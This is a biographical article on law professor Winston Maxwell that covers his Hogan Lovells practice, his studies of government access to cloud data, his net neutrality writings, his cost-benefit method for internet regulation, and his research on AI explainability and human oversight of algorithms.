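# Winston Maxwell: from Hogan Lovells partner to law professor at Télécom Paris

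## Legal training and practice at Hogan Lovells

Winston Maxwell is a professor of law at Télécom Paris, an engineering school within Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He trained at Cornell Law School and practised for years in Paris as a partner of Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, where he worked on telecommunications, media and data protection. He now researches the regulation of data and artificial intelligence. He also coordinates Operational AI Ethics, the school's teaching and research programme on workable ethical solutions for particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring and facial recognition.

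By May 2012 Maxwell was a partner in Hogan Lovells' Paris office, and he still was on 16 January 2019. By 17 October 2019 he was a professor. While practising law, he had published a book on net neutrality (the principle that internet users should have equal access to all content, services and applications online) and completed a doctoral thesis in economics. By April 2022 he was also a research fellow of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The French Academy of Technologies elected him at the end of December 2025, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Winston Maxwell, member of the French Academy of Technologies* (2026), and inducted him at the Sorbonne on 10 March 2026.

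Neither Maxwell's Télécom Paris staff profile nor *Winston Maxwell*, a biography on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the years in which he earned his Cornell degree, was admitted to either bar, joined the firm or became a partner. Hogan Lovells was formed in 2010, when the American firm Hogan & Hartson merged with the British firm Lovells, and neither biography shows whether Maxwell came from one of the two.

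### Qualifications

His Cornell degree is a JD (juris doctor), the American professional law degree, which students take after a first university degree. Graduates must still be admitted to a state bar before they can practise. Maxwell was admitted in New York, which allows a lawyer to advise clients and appear in court there, and in Paris, where members of the bar hold the title of *avocat* and may advise and plead under French law. A lawyer admitted to both bars can explain French regulation to an American company in terms its own lawyers will recognise, and this seems to have been a good part of his practice.

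The other two qualifications are academic and have no bearing on the right to practise. Maxwell holds a PhD in economics from Télécom Paris and an HDR in law from the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. The HDR (*habilitation à diriger des recherches*) ranks above the doctorate in the French system and allows its holder to supervise doctoral students. Holding the two in different disciplines is unusual, but it fits Maxwell's writing on regulation, which draws heavily on economics.

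### The Paris practice

In CERRE's *Introducing Winston Maxwell* (2022), an interview about his appointment there, Maxwell recalled that telecommunications regulation and data protection took up much of his time as a lawyer. The firm's own description of him also mentioned media law. He co-directed the firm's worldwide technology, media and telecommunications (TMT) practice, according to Virginia Tech's *Winston Maxwell*. Law firms group these three fields because the same clients tend to need all of them. For example, a company that runs a network may also distribute films over it and hold data on millions of subscribers.

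Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The CNIL (*Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés*) enforces it in France. For most of Maxwell's recorded time as a partner, the law was based on a 1995 EU directive and the national statutes that implemented it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, within a year or so of his leaving the firm. Much of his later work concerns the EU AI Act, which was passed in 2024, after he had left. It classifies AI systems by risk and sets duties accordingly.

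In 2019 the French business daily *Les Echos* and Best Lawyers, a directory that ranks lawyers by peer vote, named Maxwell "Lawyer of the Year" in both data protection law and telecommunications regulation. Such awards measure reputation and are little evidence of the work itself, but the two fields match his own account of where he spent his time.

Little is public about Maxwell's individual clients, except for Google. On 17 October 2019 he gave a talk in English at Assas, the Paris law university, titled "Defending Google on Personal Data Matters: An Insider's Experience". The announcement, Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' *Defending Google on Personal Data Matters* (2019), described him as Google's "principal outside counsel in data protection matters in France". It said he would explain, without revealing confidential information, how he had organised the company's defence in "several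 high-profile personal data cases" and how an international firm works with a large internet company on complex litigation.

The announcement names no case and gives no years, so it does not link Maxwell to any particular one of Google's several well-known data protection disputes in France in the 2010s. It does establish his role as principal outside counsel. Outside counsel is a lawyer whom a company hires from an independent firm rather than its own staff, and the principal one ordinarily coordinates the whole defence. Maxwell therefore saw data regulation from the regulated company's side for years.

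### The 2012 study of government access to cloud data

The firm also published research under its lawyers' names, and one paper drew Maxwell into a public argument. Around 2011, European companies and universities were moving their files and email to cloud services, which store data on remote servers run by outside providers. The largest providers were American, and many Europeans feared that the USA Patriot Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism statute, gave the American government uniquely broad powers over any data those providers held. Some European competitors advertised their location as a protection.

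Maxwell and Wolf (2012), in *A Global Reality*, set out to test that belief. Christopher Wolf, the co-author, directed the firm's privacy practice jointly with a colleague and worked in Washington. The two took ten countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They put the same six questions to experienced local lawyers in each and set out the answers in a chart, which reduces to this:

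| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| May the government require a cloud provider to disclose customer data in an investigation? | Yes in all ten |
| May a provider hand over customer data on an informal request? | No in the United States and Japan. Yes in the other eight, except for personal data without a legal purpose; France and Germany also exempt electronic communications |
| Must the provider notify the customer? | No in eight. Yes in Germany, and in the United States for the content of files and messages, with exceptions in both |
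| May the government monitor communications that pass through the provider's systems? | Yes in all ten |
| Can a judge review orders to disclose? | Yes in all ten, either before the order or on a later challenge |
| Can the government reach data that the provider keeps on servers abroad? | Yes in eight. In Germany and Japan generally only with the other country's cooperation |

From these answers, Maxwell and Wolf found that every government in the sample can compel a provider to disclose data. In most of the countries, the authorities can demand data stored elsewhere if the provider has a local branch or subsidiary. If it has neither, governments can turn to mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one state gathers evidence at another's request. Maxwell and Wolf concluded that customers cannot put data out of governments' reach by choosing a provider in a "safe" country, that it is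 wrong to assume American authorities have greater access than those of other advanced economies, and that businesses telling customers otherwise were misleading them.

According to the country chapters, French authorities, for example, could carry out "security interceptions" without a court order and, under some conditions, require encryption services to hand over keys. In the United Kingdom, a minister, not a judge, signed interception warrants, and the details had to stay secret. In serious cases, German federal police could plant a government-issued virus, the "Federal Trojan", to search a provider's servers.

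The paper does well at correcting the popular belief that European law kept the police out of European servers. But its yes-or-no format hides important differences. A warrant that a judge grants in advance and a right to complain to a judge afterwards both count as "yes" to the fifth question, though they are very different for the person under investigation. The American advantage on informal requests is also smaller than it looks, because in most of the other countries the exception for personal data already covers what people mostly worry about. The protection this exception gives varies by country. In Denmark, a police investigation is itself a valid reason for a provider to hand over the data.

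The American chapter is also less reassuring than the conclusion. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which governs most such requests, investigators needed a search warrant, and therefore probable cause, to obtain email up to 180 days old. They could obtain older email, and documents of any age, with a subpoena or a court order issued on a lower standard. Documents make up much of what a business keeps in the cloud. Maxwell and Wolf noted that one federal appeals court had recently required a warrant for all stored email, but the ruling bound courts in only four states.

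The most serious criticism concerned foreigners. It came within months from van Hoboken, Arnbak and van Eijk (2012) of the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam. In *Cloud Computing in Higher Education and Research Institutions*, a study for the body that coordinates computing in Dutch higher education, they wrote that some of the information in circulation was "somewhat biased", because American companies had a commercial interest in calming European fears. They cited as examples a speech by the American ambassador to the EU, which Maxwell and Wolf had quoted with approval, and the Hogan Lovells paper, describing the firm as "a law firm for the cloud industry".

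A charge of bias does not refute a study, and these two studies agree on a surprising amount. Van Hoboken and his co-authors also thought that the Patriot Act had created few new powers and that the location of the server hardly matters. They even quoted the Hogan Lovells paper on the American position on jurisdiction. But they disagreed with it about who is protected. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not cover foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection with the United States. Section 1881a of the surveillance title of the US Code, enacted in 2008, allows the intelligence agencies to collect data on non-Americans outside the country without suspicion against any individual. A special court approves the programme once a year but does not rule on each target.

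Maxwell and Wolf had not dealt with section 1881a. Their pages on intelligence covered orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and National Security Letters, which reach subscriber details and transaction records but no content. For FISA orders they cited a low figure, 96 applications for business records in 2010. They addressed foreigners at one point, noting that a federal appeals court had held in 2011 that the statutory protections for data stored in the United States extend to non-citizens. That ruling helps a European in an ordinary criminal investigation, but it does not settle the point about intelligence collection. None of the six questions was about whether a country treats foreigners worse than its own citizens, though that was surely the question for a European customer of an American cloud to ask.

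A second, less noticed disagreement concerns the treaties. For Maxwell and Wolf, mutual assistance makes borders "much less significant", since the data can travel anyway. Van Hoboken and colleagues accepted that governments will usually obtain what they want "in one way or another", but they thought a provider with no American activities offered some additional legal protection, although a takeover could end it overnight. A treaty request passes through the authorities of the country where the data is held and is subject to European human rights law, which protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction whatever their nationality. A direct demand to a provider with American business bypasses both those authorities and that law. Their view seems right, since data can be reachable everywhere without being reachable on the same terms.

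A second paper, *A Sober Look at National Security Access to Data in the Cloud*, replied to critics in May 2013. It addressed section 1881a directly and compared it with the rules for similar investigations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the American provision imposed at least as much due process and oversight as the others. On this view, critics had been comparing "apples to oranges" by measuring American intelligence work against ordinary European criminal procedure.

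The methodological complaint is fair. European intelligence law also allowed broad surveillance, and the Amsterdam study had itself cited Sweden, where since 2009 an agency could monitor all cross-border telephone and internet traffic without a warrant. The defence of section 1881a is weaker. It relies on judicial oversight, but the special court's checks protect Americans. According to the Amsterdam study, the court checks that the targets are foreigners abroad, that purely domestic messages are excluded, and that the procedures respect the Fourth Amendment.

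In June 2013, weeks after the second paper, newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency obtained data from large American internet companies. The US government acknowledged that PRISM relied on section 1881a. Caspar Bowden, an independent privacy researcher who had been warning about the provision, spoke at a digital rights conference the same week. His slides, Open Rights Group's *How to wiretap the Cloud without anybody noticing* (2013), have a heading "Cloudwash", under which they list material from the US mission to the EU, the law firm Linklaters and a "Hogan Lovells report", without specifying which of the two. Bowden thought such material fallaciously advised foreigners not to worry on the grounds that American law protects its own citizens well. Later that year, in a briefing for the European Parliament, *The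 US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programmes (PRISM)*, he traced the problem to three words, "remote computing services", which had brought cloud providers within the 2008 law. He wrote that apparently no one had noticed the words at the time.

The disclosures did not change the authors' general position. SCL's *A Global Reality* (August 2013) mentioned PRISM and restated the ten-country comparison. The firm went on to produce five papers on the subject, including one on Latin America. It is difficult to judge from outside how far client interests shaped them. Maxwell acted for Google, which sold cloud services, but the Assas announcement gives no years for that work, so it is unclear whether it overlapped with the first paper.

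Maxwell returned to the subject at the end of his time in practice. In January 2019, *Hogan Lovells publishes Demystifying the U.S. CLOUD Act* (Maxwell, Brennan and Sura, 2019) presented a report on a newer American statute that lets law enforcement agencies, in certain circumstances, demand data stored abroad from any company subject to US jurisdiction. Maxwell and Wolf had written in 2012 that the United States already claimed much the same reach, although Europeans worried that the statute created a new power.

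## Writings on net neutrality and the costs of internet regulation, 2010 to 2017

Around 2010, telecoms lawyers were divided over whether the companies that carry internet traffic may treat some of it differently from the rest. Maxwell published on this question alongside his work for clients. In June 2010 the French media law journal *Légipresse* published his two-page article, *La neutralité du net et la liberté d'expression*. He signed it as a partner of Hogan Lovells and a member of a working group on net neutrality set up by Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, the junior minister for the digital economy.

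Network operators wanted to sell priority lanes to large content companies such as Google. Their opponents feared that the ordinary internet would deteriorate and that small website owners could never afford the priority lanes. The operators replied by comparing these lanes to business class, which helps pay for everyone else's flights. Maxwell reported both positions without taking a side, and devoted most of his text to illegal content.

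France was then debating laws on online copyright, internal security and online gambling. Each could lead to sites being blocked, subscriptions suspended or pages removed from search results, and critics said such measures violated net neutrality. Maxwell thought this argument wrongly treated neutrality as a new fundamental right, and that the law may forbid online what it forbids offline. He still thought blocking could do harm. A picture of a naked child may be a crime, an illustration from a paediatrics textbook or a work of art, so he thought a person had to decide which it was, normally a judge and never the telecoms company.

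He then listed what a legislator should know before ordering a block: how much it costs and who pays, whether a filter that stops 60% of attempts is good enough, and whether it keeps users' addresses, so that someone could trace the users later. He took up the same questions in his doctoral thesis six years later.

### *La neutralité d'Internet* and "quasi-neutrality"

In a January 2011 trade-press article, which Hogan Lovells put on its website, Maxwell compared the new American net neutrality rules with the proposals of Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, accepted faster delivery if the subscriber paid for it but disapproved if the content company paid. Maxwell called this a curious distinction. He also called the perfectly egalitarian internet a myth, because rich content companies already bought better delivery from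 specialist networks.

A box beside the article announced that a short book, *La neutralité d'Internet*, would be published on 10 February. Maxwell had written it with Nicolas Curien, an economist who much later sponsored his election to the Academy of Technologies. They presented it as nonpartisan. That may be true of its tone, but in both the article and the book Maxwell was fairly relaxed about commercial deals between operators and content companies.

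Frison-Roche gives the fullest account of its argument in English in *LA NEUTRALITÉ D'INTERNET* (2011), a review in *The Journal of Regulation*, which she edited. By her summary, Curien and Maxwell define neutrality as equal access to everything online and weigh this principle against four constraints. Operators have to manage traffic, or networks clog at busy hours. Someone has to pay for new infrastructure, and strict neutrality might discourage operators from investing. The third constraint is privacy, since some filtering tools inspect what people read, and the fourth is intellectual property, since equal access to everything would include pirated films.

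Because these constraints rule out full neutrality, Curien and Maxwell propose keeping as much of it as possible, which they call "quasi-neutrality". Economists would call this a second-best optimum, the best outcome available when the ideal is unattainable. It permits "efficient" discrimination, meaning different treatment that has a technical or economic justification, and forbids anticompetitive discrimination. An operator could slow large downloads at peak hours to keep calls working, but could not slow a rival's video service to protect its own. Even efficient discrimination must be transparent, so that it cannot hide anticompetitive discrimination, and subscribers must know of any limits on their service.

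For enforcement, Curien and Maxwell rely first on competition law and bring in regulation only where that falls short. This seems to be the scheme's weak point, because a rule that tolerates discrimination unless it is anticompetitive requires a reliable way to show that it is. According to Frison-Roche, they concede that abuse of a dominant position is hard to prove here because an operator's share of the market for carrying content is hard to calculate. Competition law can still reach exclusive contracts between an operator and a content company, case by case.

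Frison-Roche had no such reservations and called it "an excellent book", clear, complete and up to date. She praised its use of sociology alongside law and economics, and particularly liked its description of the camps: the "technos" (the operators), who argue about competition and cost-sharing; the "architects", who built the internet and reject regulation outright; and the "citizens", who distrust both companies and governments. Her review is almost entirely summary, with a paragraph of praise at the end, so it is better evidence of the book's contents than of the strength of its argument.

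### From the thesis to the 2017 book

Maxwell returned to blocking in his doctoral thesis in economics, *A method to assess regulatory measures designed to limit access* (2016), which he wrote in English at Télécom ParisTech, now Télécom Paris. It deals with internet intermediaries such as search engines, hosting companies and access providers, which regulators increasingly ask to keep harmful content away from users. According to the abstract, regulators do not fully take into account the side effects of these requests on third parties.

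Presses des Mines published Maxwell's open-access book *Smart(er) Internet Regulation Through Cost-Benefit Analysis* in 2017. Its jacket carries promotional endorsements from four people, including Curien, who had earlier co-written with Maxwell, and Marc Bourreau of Télécom ParisTech, which had just awarded Maxwell his doctorate.

In 2014 France allowed the police to order the blocking of sites that promote terrorism without going to court. In the chapter *Balancing fundamental rights*, Maxwell uses the government's impact assessment as an example of what he wanted to change. He reports that it assumed the sites should be blocked and examined only whether a judge or the Interior Ministry should give the order. He knew of no study estimating whether blocking would make an attack less likely.

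### The method, step by step

The quantity to maximise, which Maxwell defines in *Presenting the variables of the cost-benefit equation*, is simple to write down:

net benefit = benefit of enforcement − direct costs − indirect costs

Direct costs fall on intermediaries, their customers and taxpayers. Indirect costs include harms to privacy, expression, innovation and the working of the internet, as well as users' reactions. For example, a crackdown on file sharing may drive people to encryption, which hampers the police in much more serious cases. The measure that enforces the law most completely is rarely the best, because going from 95% to 99% enforcement can cost enormously more and gain very little.

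Officials drafting a measure begin with a questionnaire about the harm they want to address. They must say what content they are targeting, whether it puts anyone in physical danger, how many people it affects and how they would recognise success. Maxwell takes the underlying law as given. He does not assess whether copyright is too strict, for instance, although he acknowledges that its critics attribute parts of it to lobbying.

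The drafters then list every intermediary that could help, and Maxwell describes twelve kinds. A search engine can push a page down its results or drop it. A payment company can refuse to serve a seller, though this does nothing about free content. An access provider can alter its copy of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address, so that users don't reach the site. For each option, the drafters also consider whether the courts, the industry, a regulator or some mixture should be in charge, because the same block does less damage to rights if a judge has to approve it.

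In *A methodology for assessing regulatory options*, Maxwell (2017) insists that the baseline for assessing a new measure is a forecast of what would happen without it, not the situation today. The forecast takes into account changes in technology, existing laws and voluntary efforts by companies.

In Maxwell's method, drafters separate the benefits of a regulation and test the causal link for each. His example is the blocking of child abuse images. He rates the link between blocking and fewer accidental viewings as strong, but the link to fewer abused children as weak. Blocking might even increase abuse if it drove offenders into better hiding places. He would drop any benefit whose causal link was too tenuous.

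**The costs.** Direct costs are fairly easy to count. Maxwell mentions the staff whom search engines hired to handle hundreds of thousands of requests under the "right to be forgotten", after a 2014 European ruling against Google, a company he himself represented in France at some point. For the indirect costs he reviews six techniques:

- surveys of what people would pay to avoid a harm
- counting in units other than money, such as lives saved
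- borrowing a value from a comparable harm that already has one
- inferring a value from market prices, as with houses in clean and polluted areas, though he found no way to apply this to blocking
- numerical scores
- plain labels, from "low" to "extremely high"

The scores come from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. His formula multiplies the importance of the right that a measure harms by the severity of the interference and the reliability of the evidence, then divides the result by the same product for the right that the measure protects. Importance and severity are each scored 1, 2 or 4, so a severe interference with an important right stands out, with a product of 16 for those two factors. A measure is justified only if the final result is below 1.

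To choose a measure, the drafters compare the options and apply fixed constraints. They eliminate any measure that does "extremely high" harm to a fundamental right or has more than one "high" score for harm to rights or net neutrality, whatever its benefits. The analysis then goes to public consultation and to an independent reviewer. Maxwell's preferred model for the reviewer is the European Commission team that checks national telecoms regulation. After adoption, regulators review the measure periodically and withdraw it if it no longer works.

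### An example: blocking or removal on notice

In this invented example, foreign websites selling counterfeit medicines do €110 million of harm a year in some country. Payment companies are already dropping the sellers, so without a new law the harm would fall to €100 million, which is the baseline. The government could order access providers to block the sites through the DNS, or require hosting companies to remove the pages once someone notifies them.

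| | Site blocking | Removal on notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per year | €60 million | €40 million |
| Direct costs per year | €10 million | €15 million |
| Net benefit in money | €50 million | €25 million |
| Harm to expression | Medium | Medium |
| Harm to privacy | Low | Low |
| Harm to the working of the internet | High | None |

Removal prevents less harm than blocking because many sellers use hosts in countries that ignore notices. Its great advantage is that it deletes the page at the source, and the host usually has a contract with the publisher and can ask for the publisher's response. Blocking leaves the page online, puts false entries in the address directory, and can also make lawful pages on the same site unreachable.

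The "medium" rating for removal's effect on expression is also justified. In *Balancing fundamental rights*, Maxwell describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers uploaded John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859 and long out of copyright, then complained of infringement while posing as a fictitious John Stuart Mill Foundation. By his account, most of the European hosts took the book down without checking.

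Neither option breaks a constraint, since blocking has only one "high". The choice therefore depends on whether the damage to the address system is worth more or less than €25 million a year. It may also depend on an unreliable forecast. If the sellers moved quickly to new addresses and blocking prevented only €35 million of harm, the two options would be financially equal, and removal would be the better choice without anyone having to put a monetary value on that damage. The government could also do both, which the drafters would have to assess as a third option.

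Maxwell's own illustration, also with made-up figures, compares three measures against online piracy. Deep packet inspection, in which the operator looks inside the traffic, has a net benefit of €100 million a year. So does graduated response, the French system of warnings and fines for file sharers. Inspection does much worse on privacy and net neutrality, which rules it out. DNS blocking has a net benefit of €400 million a year but interferes with the network. If its advantage over graduated response on privacy and its disadvantage on expression cancel out, the legislator has to decide whether the harm to net neutrality outweighs the extra €300 million a year.

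### Can one put a price on rights?

Many people will find that last question improper. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that there are some costs no citizen should have to bear, however much others gain. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman have attacked cost-benefit analysis for "pricing the priceless". On this view, if privacy is a right, even very large economic benefits cannot justify infringing it.

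Maxwell replies partly by pointing out that courts already weigh most rights against one another. European judges use the proportionality test, which requires a measure that restricts a right to pursue a legitimate aim and do no more damage than necessary. In *Balancing fundamental rights*, he recounts the *Schecke* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice faulted a rule requiring publication of the names of people receiving farm subsidies, because the institutions had not considered less intrusive ways to be transparent. His method requires a similar comparison of alternatives by the harm they do. He addresses Nussbaum's point through the constraints, which rule out the worst intrusions regardless of the benefits.

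In *Strengths and weaknesses of the proposed methodology and areas for future research*, Maxwell also notes that regulators already put a monetary value on a statistical life, about $7 million in one American estimate and €1 million in the European Commission's guidance. He sees no reason why they could not do the same for lesser losses. Four years in prison might count as four years of lost life, and researchers could use that as a reference point for valuing smaller losses of privacy and expression. The figures would serve only to compare options and would not bind any court.

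This second argument is much less convincing. If the Commission's €1 million is spread over an assumed forty remaining years of life, four years in prison come to €100,000. The American estimate gives several times as much. A deeper problem is that such values generally reflect what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, whereas Maxwell's own chapter on rights describes much speech as a public good, whose benefits go largely to others. Adding up each silenced person's losses would therefore miss a good part of the damage.

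The method can mostly do without such prices, since labels are enough to discard options that are worse on every count. But labels cannot settle the final choice among the options that remain. Whoever chooses blocking in the example above has judged the harm to the network to be worth less than €25 million a year. A government that orders blocking without any analysis makes the same kind of judgement without knowing the sum. Maxwell claims that the method makes trade-offs explicit, and that claim holds despite the objection.

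The labels are more of a worry, because a measure's approval depends on whether someone writes "high" or "extremely high". Maxwell accepted that officials tend to work backwards from what their minister has already decided, and he thought independent review would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. He suggested that the Commission issue standard ratings, for example that deep packet inspection normally does "high" or "extremely high" harm to privacy. National authorities could depart from these ratings if they gave reasons. He found encouragement in SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that scored police surveillance techniques from 1 to 10 for usefulness and from 1 to 16 for intrusion.

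He acknowledged that the method was still too complex for government agencies to use easily, and that elected politicians had little reason to accept a procedure that would limit their choices. He expected it to work best with independent regulators, whose powers legislators are usually glad to constrain.

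## Télécom Paris and research on explaining and overseeing algorithms

Maxwell moved to Télécom Paris sometime between January and October 2019, but his link with the school predates the job. Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research network for economics and finance, lists him as affiliated with the school from 2015. But it infers such dates from the signatures on publications, and the early ones probably reflect his doctoral thesis.

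By 2020 Maxwell was Director of Law and Digital Technology Studies, according to the author note to *Are AI-Based Anti-Money Laundering Systems Compatible with Fundamental Rights?*, a workshop paper from that year. The post belongs to the school's department of economics and social sciences. David Bounie, the economist who headed the department, became a regular co-author. In *L'explicabilité des algorithmes est-elle un droit fondamental?* (2019), an article for *Le Monde*, Maxwell and Bounie asked whether people have a fundamental right to an explanation of what an algorithm does. They later wrote about facial recognition and StopCovid, the French contact-tracing app.

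Polytechnique Insights describes the two as co-directors of Operational AI Ethics, though Télécom Paris names only Maxwell as coordinator. The programme has five themes: bias and fairness, explainability, responsibility and liability, governance and regulation, and AI for the public interest. Its use cases include credit scoring, facial recognition, money laundering, search engines and recommendation engines. Télécom Paris says one of its aims is to translate vague concepts such as "trustworthy" AI into "operational characteristics".

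### The right level of explanation

Maxwell started with explainability, which nearly everyone wanted but few could define. In March 2020, he and eight colleagues at the school proposed a way to decide what it should require. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) applies the cost-benefit reasoning of Maxwell's 2017 book to explanations. It proposes requiring an explanation only if the benefits to society exceed the costs.

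They distinguish global explanations, which describe how a whole system works, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single result. A bank gives a global explanation when it publishes a description of its credit-scoring model, and a local one when it tells a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. The local explanation in this example is also counterfactual, meaning that it identifies a small change that would have altered the outcome.

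The method begins with the context, which has four parts: who receives the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system's users need explanations for their own work. The recipient matters most in their examples. Investigators of a crash need a detailed record of everything a semi-autonomous car computed, while a driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead.

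Legal duties to explain algorithms vary a great deal. French law lets people who are subject to a government decision ask for the algorithm's parameters and their weights. Beaudouin and colleagues thought this would make it difficult for the state to use some neural networks for individual decisions unless it had good tools for explaining them. Private companies have no such general duty. For example, a grocer does not have to explain why it stopped selling a brand of crisps. But a duty may arise where a company has market power or customers depend on it.

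The system's designers then look at what is technically possible. Some tools treat the model as a black box. They change the details of a single case many times, record how the result changes, and fit a much simpler model to those results, whose weights serve as the explanation. These tools work with almost any model, but they only approximate it, so the reasons they give may not be the ones the model relied on. Other tools produce saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. Such a map might reveal that an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Engineers can also build explainability into the model from the start, for instance by combining a neural network with rules written by experts.

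Finally, the drafters choose the form and detail of the explanations by comparing benefits with seven kinds of cost:

- designing the explanation function, which has to suit each application and each country's law
- lost accuracy, if an organisation picks a weaker model because its staff can explain it
- creating and storing a log of each decision
- exposing trade secrets
- conflict with other aims such as security, since a fraudster who knows how a detector works can evade it
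- less freedom in later decisions, because whoever gives a reason implicitly promises to apply it again
- slower innovation

Some of these costs fall on the people whom explanations should protect. An automated airport gate that deletes its facial data immediately protects privacy, but a traveller whom it wrongly rejects cannot find out why, and nobody can check whether it rejects dark-skinned travellers more often. The loss of freedom in later decisions is less persuasive as a cost, because someone who wants to challenge a decision will usually regard consistency as a benefit.

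Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that the need for explanation rises on a sliding scale with the harm a system can do. They also propose that operators of risky systems submit an impact assessment to an independent body, much as draft regulations went to an independent reviewer under Maxwell's earlier method. Their approach is more a checklist than a calculation, since they suggest scoring costs and benefits as low, medium or high and do not work a case through to a result. The sliding scale also depends on explanations doing some good once people receive them, which is an empirical question.

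### The robo-advisor experiment

French law requires sellers of life insurance to explain why a contract suits the client, so that the client can make an informed decision. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested whether such explanations help customers of robo-advisors, online services that ask customers about their circumstances and recommend a financial product. Astrid Bertrand was then writing her doctoral thesis under Maxwell's direction, and the three presented the paper that June at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

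They first studied what non-expert users and consumer-protection regulators wanted from an explanation. They then built Robex, a simplified robo-advisor that recommended life insurance plans and gave reasons based on the client's own characteristics. Of the 256 participants, some saw these reasons in a mostly textual "dialogic" format, some saw them in a more visual format, and others saw no reasons. Carnot TSN's *XAI-4-AML Chair* (2025) reports that the tool sometimes made deliberately unsuitable offers and still justified them.

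Bertrand and colleagues measured understanding, trust and "appropriate reliance", which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The unsuitable offers were essential to the design because, if all the advice had been good, the study could not have distinguished gullible participants from discerning ones.

Explanations in general improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance. The dialogic format increased trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the users' detriment. In its account of a seminar where Bertrand presented the study, Télécom Paris calls the explanations counterproductive, which is somewhat stronger than the published result. The robo-advisor was fictitious, and people may read more carefully when their own savings are at stake.

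Even so, the result is a problem for the 2020 framework, because requiring an explanation that brings no benefit only adds costs. Bertrand's thesis suggests designing interfaces that encourage curiosity and scepticism instead.

### Money laundering

The insurance study came out of a larger project on banks. The French National Research Agency (ANR) funded that project with €600,000 for four years from February 2020, according to its *Explainable artificial intelligence for anti-money laundering*. Bounie, Maxwell and the mathematician Stephan Clémençon held the associated research chair in partnership with the consultancy PwC, according to Télécom Paris' *Explainable AI for anti money laundering (XAI-4-AML)*. The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, also took part.

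Banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Most use several hundred fixed scenarios, each with its own rules. When a transaction matches one, the system raises an alert, and staff at several levels decide whether to report it to Tracfin, the finance ministry's intelligence unit. More than 90% of alerts are false. The system also catches little. Estimates of the share of criminal money that the authorities seize range from about 1%, a figure ANR attributes to the director of Europol, to 5%, according to Carnot TSN.

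Machine learning might do better, but it fits badly with how supervisors work. A bank has to list the risks its customers present and prove that it has a scenario for each one. A model that looks for abnormal behaviour has no scenarios to show. To find out what supervisors would accept instead, Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues, including Maxwell, held workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals for *AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (2024). They identified seven needs. Supervisors use explanations as audit evidence, for example to establish why a system missed signs of crime and whether the failure reveals a flaw that merits a sanction. A customer choosing insurance needs a quite different explanation, which supports the 2020 paper's emphasis on the recipient.

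Maxwell told Carnot TSN that the insurance result could also apply to the staff who review alerts. He thought too many explanations would make them trust the tool and become less vigilant. This is plausible but unproven. Professionals who see hundreds of false alerts have good reason to distrust the tool, though they may also get bored.

Bertrand, Maxwell and Xavier Vamparys also argued, in a 2021 article whose abstract Institut Louis Bachelier reproduces, that the monitoring itself was hard to reconcile with European fundamental rights. They found the laws requiring it too vague, and saw no way to measure its effectiveness and so to show that it was strictly necessary. The monitoring covered offences from terrorism to tax fraud, although European case law reserves such intrusive measures for the most serious crimes. Their other objections were that banks never told people when an alert had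 targeted them, and that no institution examined effectiveness and rights together.

### Human control of algorithms

The usual answer to such worries is to require a human in the loop. Maxwell's HDR thesis, *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques* (2022), takes "a critical look", in the words of its subtitle, at that requirement. In March 2023 he summarised the thesis in a talk of the same title at a seminar on AI and finance that the school ran with the ACPR.

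He started with European law's vocabulary, which he called chaotic. It includes human oversight, human intervention, human guarantee and individual re-examination by non-automated means, among other terms. He sorted these into checks on a whole system and checks on single decisions. The right-hand column below applies each to an invented bank that blocks suspicious payments.

| Check | What a person does | At the bank |
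|---|---|---|
| Whole system: design | Chooses the parameters and their weights | Decides how much a new payee adds to the fraud score |
| Whole system: tests and audits | Verifies regularly that the model is still relevant and unbiased | Compares false alerts across groups of customers every quarter |
| Whole system: human on the loop | Watches the system run and can interrupt it | Suspends automatic blocks when alerts triple overnight |
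| Single decision: human in the loop | Reviews the case before the decision | Examines an alert before blocking the payment |
| Single decision: challenge | Reconsiders after the person objects | Hears the customer and can release the payment |

In a review before a decision, the reviewer may have information about the case that the algorithm lacked, or only what the algorithm had. Maxwell also lists a "court" approach, in which the reviewer presumably hears the case as a judge would.

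Not everyone would call all five of these oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) restricts the word to people who can intervene but whose approval is not a necessary step in each decision. On that definition, an analyst who must approve every block is part of the decision process and does not oversee it. Some of the disagreement is linguistic. Maxwell pointed out at the seminar that the English text of the EU AI Act has "human oversight" where the French has *contrôle humain*, and that the two do not mean quite the same thing. The distinction also matters in practice, because a bank that counts its analysts as the oversight may have nobody checking them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also argues that good on-the-loop supervision may protect people better than the in-the-loop review that the GDPR's wording seems to demand, which is in keeping with Maxwell's subtitle.

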